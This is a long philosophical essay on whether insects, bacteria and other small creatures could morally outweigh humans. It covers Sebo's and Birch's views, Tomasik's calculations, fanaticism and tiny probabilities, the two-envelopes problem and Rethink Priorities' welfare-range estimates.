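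In terms of the odds rule, Sebo argues for a higher credence in the conclusion, supposing the premises are true. If he is right, the reductio is weaker evidence against totalism and the other premises. But he gives no new reason to believe them, so someone who already doubted that pleasure is all that matters can go on doubting it.

He does not expect utilitarians to start breeding ants, partly because nobody knows how to give ants good lives. If Adelstein is right that the typical insect life contains more suffering than happiness, then by the same reasoning a policy is worse the more insects it creates.

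Sebo also thinks humanity's fate will largely determine how many sentient beings can exist in the distant future and how well they can live. A generation that neglected people to help ants might leave nobody to look after either. For now, every realistic policy produces a mix of large and small animals, so nobody faces the thought experiment's all-or-nothing choice between them.

The argument from ignorance will no longer apply if people learn to improve insects' lives on a large scale. Under the argument from survival, people deserve protection largely as caretakers. Sebo applies this argument to climate change. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so climate change might increase total pleasure while lowering the average. A utilitarian could still oppose it because it makes human extinction more likely, and extinction would prevent people from spreading happy minds, perhaps artificial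 ones, beyond the Earth. Few people who think climate change is bad would give this as their reason.

Sebo expects the best population in the long run to be either far more beings much smaller than us or far fewer beings much larger. He adds that human-sized lives are not a neutral standard. A planet of eight billion humans would look like Parfit's repugnant conclusion to a few vast minds, and we would look to ants like "utility monsters", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for beings who gain so much happiness from resources that a utilitarian must keep giving them more.

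### Counting the insects alive now

The rebugnant conclusion is about which beings to bring into existence. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, Adelstein uses the name for a different claim, that our treatment of insects is the most important moral issue. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how two premises could lead to this claim. The first is that we owe a being moral concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain. The second, which they call a not unreasonable scientific view, is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity.

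About 10¹⁹ (ten billion billion) insects are alive. If each counts for one millionth as much as a human, together they count for as much as 10¹³ (ten trillion) humans. There are about eight billion humans, so the insects outweigh humanity by 1,250 to 1. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance that insects are sentient, their expected weight is still 125 times humanity's. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

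| Weight of a sentient insect, compared with a human | All insects compared with humanity, if sentient | With a 10 percent chance of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.25 billion times | 125 million times |
| One millionth | 1,250 times | 125 times |
| One billionth | 1.25 times | One eighth |
| One trillionth | About one 800th | About one 8,000th |

Anyone who wants to keep humanity ahead by giving insects a low moral weight therefore needs to choose a very low one and be very sure of it. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that an insect has no moral weight and 1 percent confident that its weight is one millionth of a human's. The insect's expected weight is then 10⁻⁸, and all insects together count for as much as 100 billion humans, about twelve times the number alive.

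However large the sum of insects' interests, how we should spend the next pound depends on what difference it would make. If it would help to save a person's life and would do nothing for any insect, it should go to the person. Sebo's point about ignorance is therefore serious, but it has less force where people already affect vast numbers of insects, as farmers do when they spray their crops.

### Strong premises and mild advice

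Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that both Sebo and Jonathan Birch argue towards a radical conclusion but stop short of accepting it. In *The Moral Circle*, Sebo takes seriously the possibility that insects matter morally, and that all beings that matter have an equal stake in life, so that the best possible ant life counts for as much as the best possible elephant life. He also takes seriously the ideas that the value of lives adds up and that equal interests count equally in any species, place or time. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if all this is true, we should steer a runaway trolley away from two ants and towards a human stranger.

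They acknowledge that each of these four claims could have a real chance of being true even if the combination did not. Adams's bound allows someone with a credence of 0.7 in each claim to consistently give the combination zero credence, because the four uncertainties of 0.3 add up to 1.2, which is more than 1.

Sebo's advice is nevertheless moderate. He recommends policies that benefit both humans and nonhumans, such as ending factory farming, and some sacrifices for nonhumans while we still meet our own needs. He says humanity is at an early stage of its education and has both a right and a duty to invest in itself, though it might later have a duty to devote most of its resources to other beings.

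Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why our needs should get this protection if fish and insects collectively matter far more than we do. They compare Sebo's advice to telling a murderous slave owner to beat and lynch his slaves slightly less often. They concede that such advice might sometimes do the most good, but say it is not completely frank. They also note that the book does not explicitly consider whether to save a human stranger or ten million ants.

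The comparison with slavery is limited because it is obvious what a slave owner should do for his slaves, whereas nobody knows whether insects would be better off if there were more or fewer of them. This uncertainty is a good reason not to remake the world on their behalf, but it doesn't excuse every current practice. *Ethics for a large sentient world* (Birch, 2026) describes an insecticide unveiled in 2022 that cramps mosquitoes' wing muscles, so they cannot fly and starve to death. A quicker poison that protected people equally well would be better, whether or not the world needs fewer mosquitoes.

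In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sebo imagined twenty people drowning near a lifeboat with room for five. The rescuer should save five, but should not throw rocks at the other fifteen or conclude that they lack moral standing. The analogy shows that we can give insects low priority and still think they matter, but it does not explain why humans should come first.

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch suggests that, for public policy, we ask whether an animal is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate has a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and we know enough about it to design precautions. Birch counts all adult insects as candidates. Bees, for example, groom the antenna that a hot probe has touched, and avoid standing on a hot pad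 to feed unless the food is especially good. The brain region most likely to support such behaviour, the central complex, exists in all adult insects. It is not fully developed in larvae, which Birch classes as investigation priorities. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that several leading theories tie consciousness to the connections between parts of a brain, not to one region.

If an animal is a sentience candidate, Birch thinks we must consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk of making it suffer. He would leave that judgement to panels of 150 to 450 citizens, who would debate whether a proposed measure was permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. His critics expect such panels to favour humans, since no ordinary panel would vote to demolish London to prevent the insect deaths there each year. But if each species had seats in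 proportion to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and its degree of sentience, there would be about a hundred representatives of insects for every representative of humans, so only three members of a 303-seat panel would represent humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a bolder philosopher who keeps Birch's principles, distrusts the panels and concludes that humans should lose most of their priority.

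That philosopher would need further premises. Birch's principles forbid gratuitous suffering, but they do not require anyone to add up the interests of all species and favour the largest total. The criticism therefore applies more clearly to Sebo, who takes aggregation and equal consideration seriously, than to Birch. But it does expose a gap in Birch's account, because nearly everything depends on what counts as proportionate, and he leaves most of that to the citizens' panels.

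In a September 2025 draft, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong took no stand on whether to accept the radical conclusion or reject the principles behind it. They stated their opposite leanings only in the version that the journal *Ethics* published in April 2026.

### Which premise to give up

Someone who wants to keep humans first might begin by denying that an ant and a human have an equal stake in life. This resolves the case of the two ants on the trolley track, but not that of the 10¹⁹ insects, because the calculation already counts each insect as only a millionth of a human. For humans to come first, each insect would have to count for about a billionth of a human, or animals below some threshold of mental sophistication would have to count for nothing.

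Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find such a threshold suspiciously convenient if it lies just below humans and nobody allows for a higher one that an AI system or an engineered animal might cross. Huemer made the same complaint about the shape of Caplan's graph. The suspicion is reasonable, but such a threshold could still exist. Research might show, for instance, that intense suffering requires abilities insects lack. A defender of the threshold would need evidence of that kind, and would have to be prepared to give priority to any being with far greater abilities than ours.

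One can also deny that human and ant welfare are comparable. Sebo mentions this as an option for people who reject hedonism, and refers to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Without a common scale, one can't add up the welfare of many ants and compare the total with that of humans. But one also can't say that a human loses more by dying than an ant does, which most people who reject the rebugnant conclusion want to say.

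Someone who rejects aggregation can keep the scale of moral weights but does not add up those weights across individuals. Lohmar formulated, and rejected, a principle on which no number of tiny benefits to ants could outweigh a large benefit to one person. Such a principle avoids the conclusion that insects outweigh humanity without denying that insect suffering matters. *Caring about bugs isn't weird* expresses regret about earlier talks by the same writer, which argued that insects might count, that there are a lot of them and that we can make their lives better, because this implied that the case depends on sheer numbers. If a fly can suffer, a child who pulls off its wings does something bad, however many other flies there are.

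Other people would give up impartiality, the idea that equal interests should count equally no matter who has them. Parents are allowed to save their own child before a stranger's, and perhaps humans are likewise allowed to save humans before ants. To test this, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make the person on the trolley track a stranger from another country and suggest that the ants might come from your own yard. Personal ties then favour the ants, if they favour either side. A defender of partiality would have to treat belonging to the same species as a special tie in itself, and say how much it can outweigh.

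One could also reject the claim that only welfare matters, for example by valuing liberty too. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that caution alone does not settle whether to ban a form of fishing, because we can be cautious about hurting fish or about restricting the people who catch them. John Stuart Mill in effect put the burden of proof on those who would restrict liberty, so by his rule weak evidence of suffering would not justify a ban, though strong evidence might.

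Rejecting maximisation is a more modest step. Sebo notes that we might then deny that anyone has a duty to bring about the best world. A world of ants could be better than a world of humans without anyone having to create it, but many people will find the claim that the ants' world is better just as hard to believe as the duty to create it.

### Insects with rights

Theories based on rights face their own version of these problems, which Birch calls the insect challenge, even though they do not require us to maximise anything. If every sentient being has a right not to be harmed for trivial reasons, and insects are sentient, then people violate rights with every car journey. This conclusion does not depend on adding up the insects' interests. O'Brien (2026), in *Ethics for a tragic world*, calls the challenge one of the most difficult problems in animal ethics.

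The philosopher Peter Carruthers treats the idea of insect rights as a reductio of animal rights in general. Pepper (*In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, 2026) admits that defenders of animal rights have usually replied that insects are probably not sentient. Like Huemer's denial of insect pain, this reply depends on evidence, which may come to favor insect sentience.

Tom Regan, an early defender of animal rights, once limited strong rights to animals with, among other things, a sense of their own future. Birch objects that such a high bar might exclude chickens, cows and pigs, which most defenders of animal rights especially want to protect. He also doesn't think it helps to give insects weak rights that human interests easily override. If elephants trample a farmer's field, no believer in animal rights would let the farmer shoot the whole herd, even if there were many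 other hungry elephants.

Pepper would give insects strong rights and accepts that these sometimes conflict with people's rights to food and health. When these rights conflict, we may consider how much each side would lose, and an insect may lose less than a person. Killing the insect still wrongs it, so we have a duty to look for less harmful methods.

Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, replies that a single insect rarely poses more than a minor risk to anyone. Insects threaten a harvest only in large numbers, and if the combined threat justifies killing all of them, we are no longer treating each one as having rights. His reply also shows why rejecting aggregation is an awkward way to defend pesticides, because the defender needs to add up the small harms that insects do to people while refusing to add up the small harms that people do to insects.

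Birch explores an alternative from Mahatma Gandhi. In 1926 a mill owner in Ahmedabad asked Gandhi whether he could kill about sixty stray dogs, some with symptoms of rabies, and Gandhi said yes. He held that we should harm no living being, but that a duty to care for ourselves or our dependents can override this if the harm is unavoidable and as small as possible. Birch restricts the principle to beings that are plausibly sentient. On this view, a parent may hang an insecticide-treated net over a child's bed even if it kills a million mosquitoes, because "numbers have no role". The parent has a duty to look after the child but not the mosquitoes, even though the child has no higher moral status than a mosquito.

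This view rejects both aggregation and impartiality, and Pepper argues that it goes too far. It would seem to let a parent kill a million children to save their own. Birch answers that Gandhi combined duties of care with a commitment to nonviolence, and that people in conflict with other people almost always have peaceful options. That would make such killings very rare, but it does not explain why they would be wrong if there were no peaceful option.

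Distance is also a difficulty, because an aid worker who sends bed nets abroad has no duty of care to any particular child who will sleep under them. Birch first suggested that we might owe such a duty to humanity in general, which would also cover farmers who feed distant cities. He now largely agrees with O'Brien that duties of care do not realistically extend that far.

Without that extension, the view condemns much of modern industrial life, in which strangers feed one another by methods that kill enormous numbers of insects. Birch has reservations about Gandhi's view, and his two articles do not discuss Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's essay. But he does not draw back from this consequence, which is what they accused him of doing in his book. He calls it "a bitter pill" that he would like to be false, but says he can see reasons to think it might be true.

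## Bacteria and very small probabilities

Birch thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility that adult insects are sentient. Hardly anyone thinks this about bacteria, which have no nerve cells. But bacteria are so numerous that they might morally outweigh the insects even if they almost certainly feel nothing. Brian Tomasik works through the arithmetic on his website, Reducing Suffering.

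He gave insects a 40 percent chance of being sentient and, if they are, a 50 percent chance of counting for at least a tenth as much as a human. He did not think he could reasonably put the chance that bacteria are sentient below 10⁻⁸ (one in a hundred million). If they are sentient, he gave at least a 1 percent chance that he would weigh a bacterium within one or two orders of magnitude of a large animal. Multiplying these two probabilities by a weight of one hundredth gives his total discount of 10⁻¹².

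| | Insects | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sentience | 0.4 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance of substantial weight, if sentient | 0.5 | 10⁻² |
| That weight, compared with a human's | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| Expected weight of one individual | 0.02 | 10⁻¹² |
| Number alive | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Total, in human equivalents | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

On these figures, bacteria outweigh insects by 250 to 1 and ten billion humans by 500 million to 1.

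The number of bacteria is uncertain, but they outweigh insects even on a low estimate. Most of the estimated cells live deep under the land or the seabed, where a generation may last a thousand years or more. In one part of the South Pacific, researchers found thousands of times fewer cells beneath the seabed than earlier surveys had found at the same depths elsewhere. But the open ocean and the soil alone hold about 3.8 × 10²⁹ cells, enough for bacteria to outweigh insects by 19 to 1.

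If each bacterium counts for 10⁻¹² as much as a person, a trillion bacteria count for as much as one person, so a course of antibiotics that killed a trillion would be a serious matter. Tomasik mentions an oil spill that fed an estimated 10²³ microbes, which by his discount would count for as much as 100 billion people.

It is also unclear which acts would help. Tomasik points out that if we kill bacteria without removing their food, other bacteria will eat it and then die too. He therefore suspects that antibacterial soap increases total deaths, and that cremation prevents a great many by burning what bacteria would have eaten.

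### Why a low credence no longer helps

Someone with a low credence in insect suffering can usually reject the house argument. The same response doesn't work for bacteria, because Tomasik already assigns a tiny probability to their suffering and the expected harm is still enormous.

Letting the reductio lower the credence further doesn't help much either. Suppose someone thinks that, even if bacteria were sentient, there would be only a 1 percent chance that their interests outweighed humanity's. If this person then learns that sentience would imply that they do, the odds rule lowers a credence in bacterial sentience of 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻¹⁰. Bacteria would still count for as much as 5 × 10¹⁶ humans, about six million times the number alive. The credence would have to fall below about one in 60 quadrillion for bacteria to count for less than humanity with the other discounts unchanged.

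As with fish, the credence arguably should not fall at all, because people who approve of antibiotics did not first work out whether bacteria feel anything.

If the conclusion is absurd, the mistake may lie elsewhere. Perhaps biology supports a much lower probability, or the probability should fall as the number of beings rises. Perhaps we shouldn't maximise expected value when the chances are this small. Or there may be no such thing as the expected weight of a bacterium.

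### The evidence on single cells

Some scientists would give a far higher figure than Tomasik's. In 2016 the psychologist Arthur Reber proposed the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, the theory that every living organism is conscious and has experiences that feel good or bad. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* (2026) defends a similar view and dates the origin of consciousness to the first single-celled organisms, about 3.8 billion years ago.

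Part of the case rests on behaviour. *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria* (2025) reports that microorganisms can respond differently to the same situation depending on their past. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) cites the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell that habituates, meaning it gradually stops reacting to a repeated stimulus. It also cites studies in which researchers anaesthetised individual cells.

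This evidence is weak. Critics of Reber's theory reply that chance differences in protein levels make cells behave differently from one another, and that bacteria respond to their surroundings through chemical signalling pathways, which need not involve feeling. Huemer's doubt about the evidence from anaesthetised insects applies to cells too. *Physarum* is also not a bacterium, and its cells are much larger and more complex.

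Reber also makes a more theoretical argument, the Emergentist's Dilemma, that consciousness could not have arisen naturally at some point between bacteria and animals, so bacteria must already have had it. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) rejects this, arguing that single cells sense their surroundings but are not sentient, and that sensing evolved early and requires no nervous system. Reber's argument also seems to prove too much. If bacteria are conscious, either consciousness emerged when they arose from lifeless chemicals, which means it can emerge, or the chemicals were conscious too.

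Some of the disagreement is about what "sentience" means. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) uses the word at the level of cells to mean that an organism regulates itself in ways that are sensitive to what is good or bad for it. Bacteria plainly do this, since they swim towards food and away from poisons. But the paper attributes conscious experience only to more complex forms of organisation, which typically include a nervous system. Calling cells "sentient" in this sense therefore leaves open whether they suffer.

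*Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) asks what precautions researchers should take when they revive brain tissue. It discusses three alternative theories of consciousness and calls the cellular one the most speculative. It says the research is far from proving that cells are conscious, but also that the absence of neurons is not an entirely convincing reason to deny that a process could be conscious.

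None of this work yields a number, but it seems to support a credence that is low, though not astronomically low. Suppose a reader gives a 1 percent chance that consciousness does not require a nervous system, and a 1 percent chance that, if so, bacteria have it and can suffer. The combined probability is one in 10,000, roughly an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. The reader would need a theory of consciousness far more secure than any that now exists to get down to one in 60 quadrillion. Biology therefore makes the problem worse, because at one in 10,000, and with Tomasik's other discounts, bacteria would count for 5 × 10²² humans.

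### Whether the numbers should lower the probability

A larger number of bacteria gives us no reason to think each one less likely to be sentient. Biologists estimated from samples that there are 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria, and finding ten times as many under the seabed would not change how likely any of them is to be sentient. Promises differ because their size can affect how believable they are. If a stranger offers to repay a loan a thousandfold, we trust him less than if he offers to double it, because a liar can promise a large sum as easily as a small one.

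A stranger argument treats the number of bacteria as evidence that they are not sentient. Suppose each of us should reason as if we had been picked at random from all sentient beings. If bacteria were sentient, the chance of being picked as a human would be less than one in 10²⁰. Being human would then be overwhelming evidence that bacteria are not sentient, and the more bacteria there are, the stronger this evidence would be. This would remove the problem, but only if the pool includes beings that, like bacteria, could never wonder which kind of being they are.

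Bacteria are so alike that probably either nearly all of them are sentient or none are. If Tomasik's figure of 10⁻⁸ is right, then, a person who makes sacrifices for bacteria has a 99.999999 percent chance of helping no sentient being. If each bacterium instead had a separate 10⁻⁸ chance of being sentient, we could be practically certain that about 5 × 10²² of them were.

### Pascal's bugging

Sebo calls this problem "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. A mugger asks you for $10 and promises to return $20 tomorrow. You don't believe him, so you refuse. He then promises larger and larger sums. You trust each new promise less than the last, but if the sums grow faster than your trust shrinks, the expected value of paying will eventually exceed $10. Sebo's version replaces the sums of money with microbes, which certainly exist but are very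 unlikely to be sentient and would have very little welfare if they were. Microbes could outweigh both humans and ants while probably having no welfare at all, unlike the ants in the rebugnant conclusion, which outweigh humans because they are numerous and happy.

Sebo thinks the real test for utilitarians is beings with a chance of sentience around 0.000001 percent, which is also Tomasik's figure. Sebo suggests nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons, as a realistic example. By one estimate there are between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, and nematodes may have most of them.

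Philosophers call the general principle behind such cases fanaticism. It holds that for any guaranteed good and any chance above zero, however small, there is some finite prize so large that the chance of winning it is better than the guaranteed good. Expected value maximisation implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable a prize can be.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid favouring tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, so you accept them all. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years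 that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

To avoid this result, you must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it sometimes permits you to turn down a prize, however much larger, because the chance of winning it is slightly lower. Most ways of dismissing bacteria because they are very unlikely to matter morally are timid.

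### Ignoring small chances or limiting value

The simplest response is to treat every sufficiently small probability as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. If we ignored anything less likely than one in a million, Tomasik's calculation would no longer include bacteria, but a reader who put the probability at one in 10,000 would still have to include them.

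Beckstead and Thomas object that this rule depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with a probability of one half. Those years could go in millions of slightly different ways, each less likely than one in a million, and if we listed them separately, the rule would have us ignore them all. A better version ignores only the best and worst results of each option, up to some small total probability, except when the options are otherwise tied. Under this version, concern for bacteria could still decide between burial and cremation for a family that liked both equally, but not whether a sick child should take antibiotics.

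The improved rule is still timid, and Beckstead and Thomas give a further argument against timidity. Suppose a raffle ticket has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. It would clearly be better if a win normally saved 10,000 lives but saved only 999 in one winning case out of a hundred. A second change could raise the normal number to 100,000 and lower the number in the bad case to 998. After a thousand such changes, a win normally saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives but saves nobody in the bad case. If every change was an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, although the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 0.1 to 0.099. A theory that is timid about this fall implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

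Another response is to put a limit on value. Suppose no amount of suffering could be worse than the suffering of a trillion people. A 10⁻⁸ chance that bacteria suffer would then matter no more than the certain suffering of 10,000 people, however many bacteria there were. This would be a serious concern, but it would not displace every other one.

But limits on value have odd consequences. If the universe is already close to the limit, what we do hardly matters. Beckstead and Thomas observe that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could not become trivial just because many wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events in ancient Egypt. A limit on how bad things can get is especially hard to believe, since an extra year of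 misery does not seem to matter less when there has already been so much. The argument about bacteria is mostly about suffering, so that limit is the relevant one.

### Accepting the result or setting the rule aside

Sebo would accept Pascal's bugging in theory. He gives the same reasons as for the rebugnant conclusion, adding that the point of moral theory is to improve our thinking, not just to confirm what we already believe. He also considers ways to avoid the result in practice. We can leave microbes out of our decisions if we know nothing about what is good for them and can do nothing for them. But if we know even a little, that knowledge multiplied by 5 × 10³⁰ may still be decisive. He thinks it would be rash to say there is no chance that microbes have experiences, and more plausible that their expected welfare is low enough for larger animals to outweigh them.

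Anyone who accepts the result for bacteria may have to accept a similar one for atoms. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If each had an expected weight of 10⁻³⁰ of a human, together they would outweigh the bacteria by 20 to 1. Beckstead and Thomas add that theories which always favour a large enough payoff also rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every finite good. Someone who follows such a theory might neglect bacteria too, and look for ways to make an infinite payoff slightly more likely.

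Others question the rule itself. Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), argues that people managed without decision theory for most of history and can set it aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox or bad results. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects but fails at extreme speeds. He argues that some objections to rejecting fanaticism apply only to crude versions of that position, and that fanatics face the remaining objections too. Tarsney, in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), defends an intermediate view on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

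The devil's trades involve only years of one's own life, and they cast as much doubt on the expected value rule as the bacteria do. A person who distrusts the rule at probabilities of 10⁻⁸ therefore has a reason that is independent of any wish to go on using soap. Without such a reason, it would be fair to complain that Schwitzgebel's position lets people abandon the rule whenever they dislike its results. There is less reason to distrust the rule at one in 10,000, where people buy insurance and wear seat belts.

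### The two-envelopes problem

The calculation may go wrong before anyone applies a decision rule. Suppose an organism is equally likely to matter as much as a human or a thousandth as much.

| | If they count equally | If the organism counts for 1/1000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the organism, in humans | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Value of a human, in organisms | 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 |

In the first row, the organism is worth about half a human. In the second, a human is worth about 500 organisms, so the organism is worth about 1/500 of a human. Both rows use the same probabilities and differ only in the unit.

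The effect is far larger for bacteria. Suppose there is a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that a bacterium counts for a hundredth of a human, and that otherwise it counts for 10⁻³⁰ of a human. If we use a human as the unit, a bacterium is worth 10⁻¹² of a human on average, which is Tomasik's figure, and all the bacteria on Earth are worth 5 × 10¹⁸ people. If we use a bacterium as the unit, a human is worth about 10³⁰ bacteria on average, and all the bacteria on Earth are worth five people.

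The name comes from a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to contain half as much or twice as much, which averages to 1.25 times your amount, so it seems you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. The mistake is that "your amount" stands for a different sum in each case. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, your amount is $10 when the other envelope holds twice as much and $20 when it holds half as much, so switching either gains $10 or loses $10.

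Dollars solve the puzzle because they are worth the same whichever envelope you picked. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* argues that we have such a common unit when we are uncertain about facts, but not when we are uncertain about morality. Suppose we have settled that only the firing rate of certain neurons matters. We know the rate for a human, and think two elephants together are equally likely to have half that rate or twice it. The elephants' expected value is then 1.25 humans, and the calculation is valid.

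Suppose we know all about elephants' brains, but are torn between a moral theory on which two elephants matter half as much as a human and one on which they matter twice as much. If we set the human's value at 1 in both theories and take averages, the human gets 1 and the elephants get 1.25. But multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks our options. If we do this to the first theory, the averages become 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. Tomasik sees no correct way to choose between these scales.

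He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has a faction, and the factions bargain over how to spend money and effort. If they simply divided a budget of £1 billion in proportion to the credence in each theory, a theory with a credence of 10⁻⁸ would control £10.

Shiller, in *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, defends measuring moral weight in human units when the uncertainty is factual. If you prick your finger, you know how bad it feels, and learning how your pain compares with a chicken's would not change that feeling. The discovery should therefore change your estimate for the chicken and leave the human value fixed. Shiller warns against relying on the resulting estimates for species very distant from us, which would include bacteria. But if his reasoning extends to them, and whether they feel anything is a matter of fact, the original calculation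 is still valid.

### Tomasik's graded sentience

In a 2016 note, Tomasik called his earlier talk of a "probability of sentience" confused, because he had come to think that many disagreements about consciousness are mostly ethical rather than factual. On that view, the figure of 10⁻⁸ would represent uncertainty about how much to care about bacteria, and there would be no correct way to average such uncertainties into a single weight.

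He proposes instead that sentience comes in degrees. Bacteria have rudimentary forms of processes that are more developed in animals, so he thinks they deserve some concern, but extremely little. He writes on Reducing Suffering that he would probably let vast numbers of bacteria be born and soon die to spare one mosquito the same fate. He still thinks insects matter a great deal, because they are agents whose brains do many of the same things as ours.

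Giving each bacterium a tiny moral weight does not automatically solve the problem, because that weight is still multiplied by 5 × 10³⁰. On Tomasik's figures, there are five trillion bacteria for every insect, so insects matter more in total only if one insect matters more than five trillion bacteria. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so a five-milligram insect has the mass of about five billion bacteria. The insect must therefore matter at least a thousand times as much as bacteria per gram.

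Tomasik accepts something like this. He has drawn a graph of moral value per gram that is low for bacteria, peaks among small animals and falls again for humans. He grants that the hump may look inelegant and is difficult to explain. He values insects highly for their size partly because their brains are efficient and each insect is an agent, but bacteria are arguably even more efficient, and each of them is an agent too. He suggests that value rises faster than size up to about the level of insects and more slowly than size after that, which he calls "a subtle and non-obvious stance".

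Huemer criticised Caplan for drawing a curve that rose exactly where he needed it to, and the same criticism could be made of Tomasik's curve. Tomasik replies that most animal advocates have a similar hump in theirs without noticing it. They value a chicken as much as a dog, and so more per gram, but they give bacteria no weight. This shows that others weigh animals in a similar way, but they too could have fitted their weights to the same intuition.

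Tomasik's view of consciousness gives him a better defence. If a weight only expresses how much someone cares, it has to fit that person's intuitions, and he cannot be accused of distorting a measurement. But for the same reason, his curve gives nobody else grounds to think that bacteria matter so little. Someone who cared equally about every gram of living matter would rank bacteria far above insects, and Tomasik could only reply that he does not share their concern.

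## Moral weight estimates that favour small animals

Tomasik chose weights that fitted how much he cared about different animals. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published weights for eleven farmed species, which it had tried to derive from evidence about the animals themselves. It valued a chicken at about a third of a human and a bee at about a fourteenth, more than a salmon. Many people found this hard to believe, and some took it as a reductio of the method.

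### How the estimates work

The figures are "welfare ranges", the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given time. Lohmar used the same term for whole lives. Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, and his colleagues assumed hedonism and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. On these assumptions, an hour of a chicken's worst suffering matters less than an hour of a human's worst suffering only if it is less intense.

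Nobody can measure intensity directly, so the team looked for traits that might go with it. Some theorists think an animal uses pleasure and pain to track what is good or bad for it, others that it uses them to compare its options on a single scale, and others that it uses them to learn. Each theory suggests abilities to look for, such as reversal learning, in which an animal stops doing what used to earn a reward and switches to something else. The team searched the scientific literature for more than 90 such traits.

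Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* how the team turned the findings into numbers. If reviewers judged that a species was likely to have a trait, the team assigned a probability between 0.75 and 1. The team assigned "lean no" a probability between 0.25 and 0.5, and "unknown" a probability of zero. A computer then drew a possible set of traits for each species 10,000 times, each time adding up the traits and comparing the total with that of humans, who were assumed to have every trait.

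Eight models make this comparison in different ways. If an animal has half the traits, a model that counts them gives it a welfare range of 0.5, while one that cubes the totals gives it 0.5³, or 0.125. A ninth model compares only numbers of neurons, and all nine have equal weight. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so the ninth model gives a chicken about 0.003. The team then adjusted for species that may experience time faster or slower than humans do, and multiplied the result by the probability that the species is sentient.

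| Animal | Average probability of sentience | Median welfare range (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.88 | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.33 |
| Bee | 0.47 | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | 0.15 |
| Shrimp | 0.43 | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.19 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.29 | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.04 |

The means come from Duffy's version of the calculation, whose medians differ slightly from the published ones. People usually quote the medians, but anyone calculating expected benefits needs the means. For shrimp the mean is six times the median, because the models include some chance that a shrimp's welfare range is larger than a human's.

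The figure for chickens does not imply that three chickens are worth one person, since people live much longer. In Fischer's example of how to use such a figure, a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and moving her out of a cage takes her from half as badly off as a hen can be to a quarter as badly off. Each year out of the cage then does as much good as a tenth of a quarter, or 0.025, of a year of healthy human life.

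Low estimates partly reflect how little is known about the animals. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* notes that reviewers marked most traits of black soldier flies and silkworms as unknown. Fischer raised the mean for chickens to 0.40 and for black soldier flies to 0.073 in his later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which left out larvae such as silkworms.

Rethink Priorities' *Theories of welfare and welfare range estimates* argues that rejecting hedonism would probably change the gap between humans and animals by a factor of less than ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories.

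### Fischer's defence of surprising results

Fischer expected people to balk at results like these, but argued that they would usually be wrong to do so. A welfare range has no practical implications by itself. The conclusion that charities should move money from people to chickens also requires a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and some facts about costs. If that conclusion seems absurd, there is at least as much reason to doubt those premises as to doubt the welfare range.

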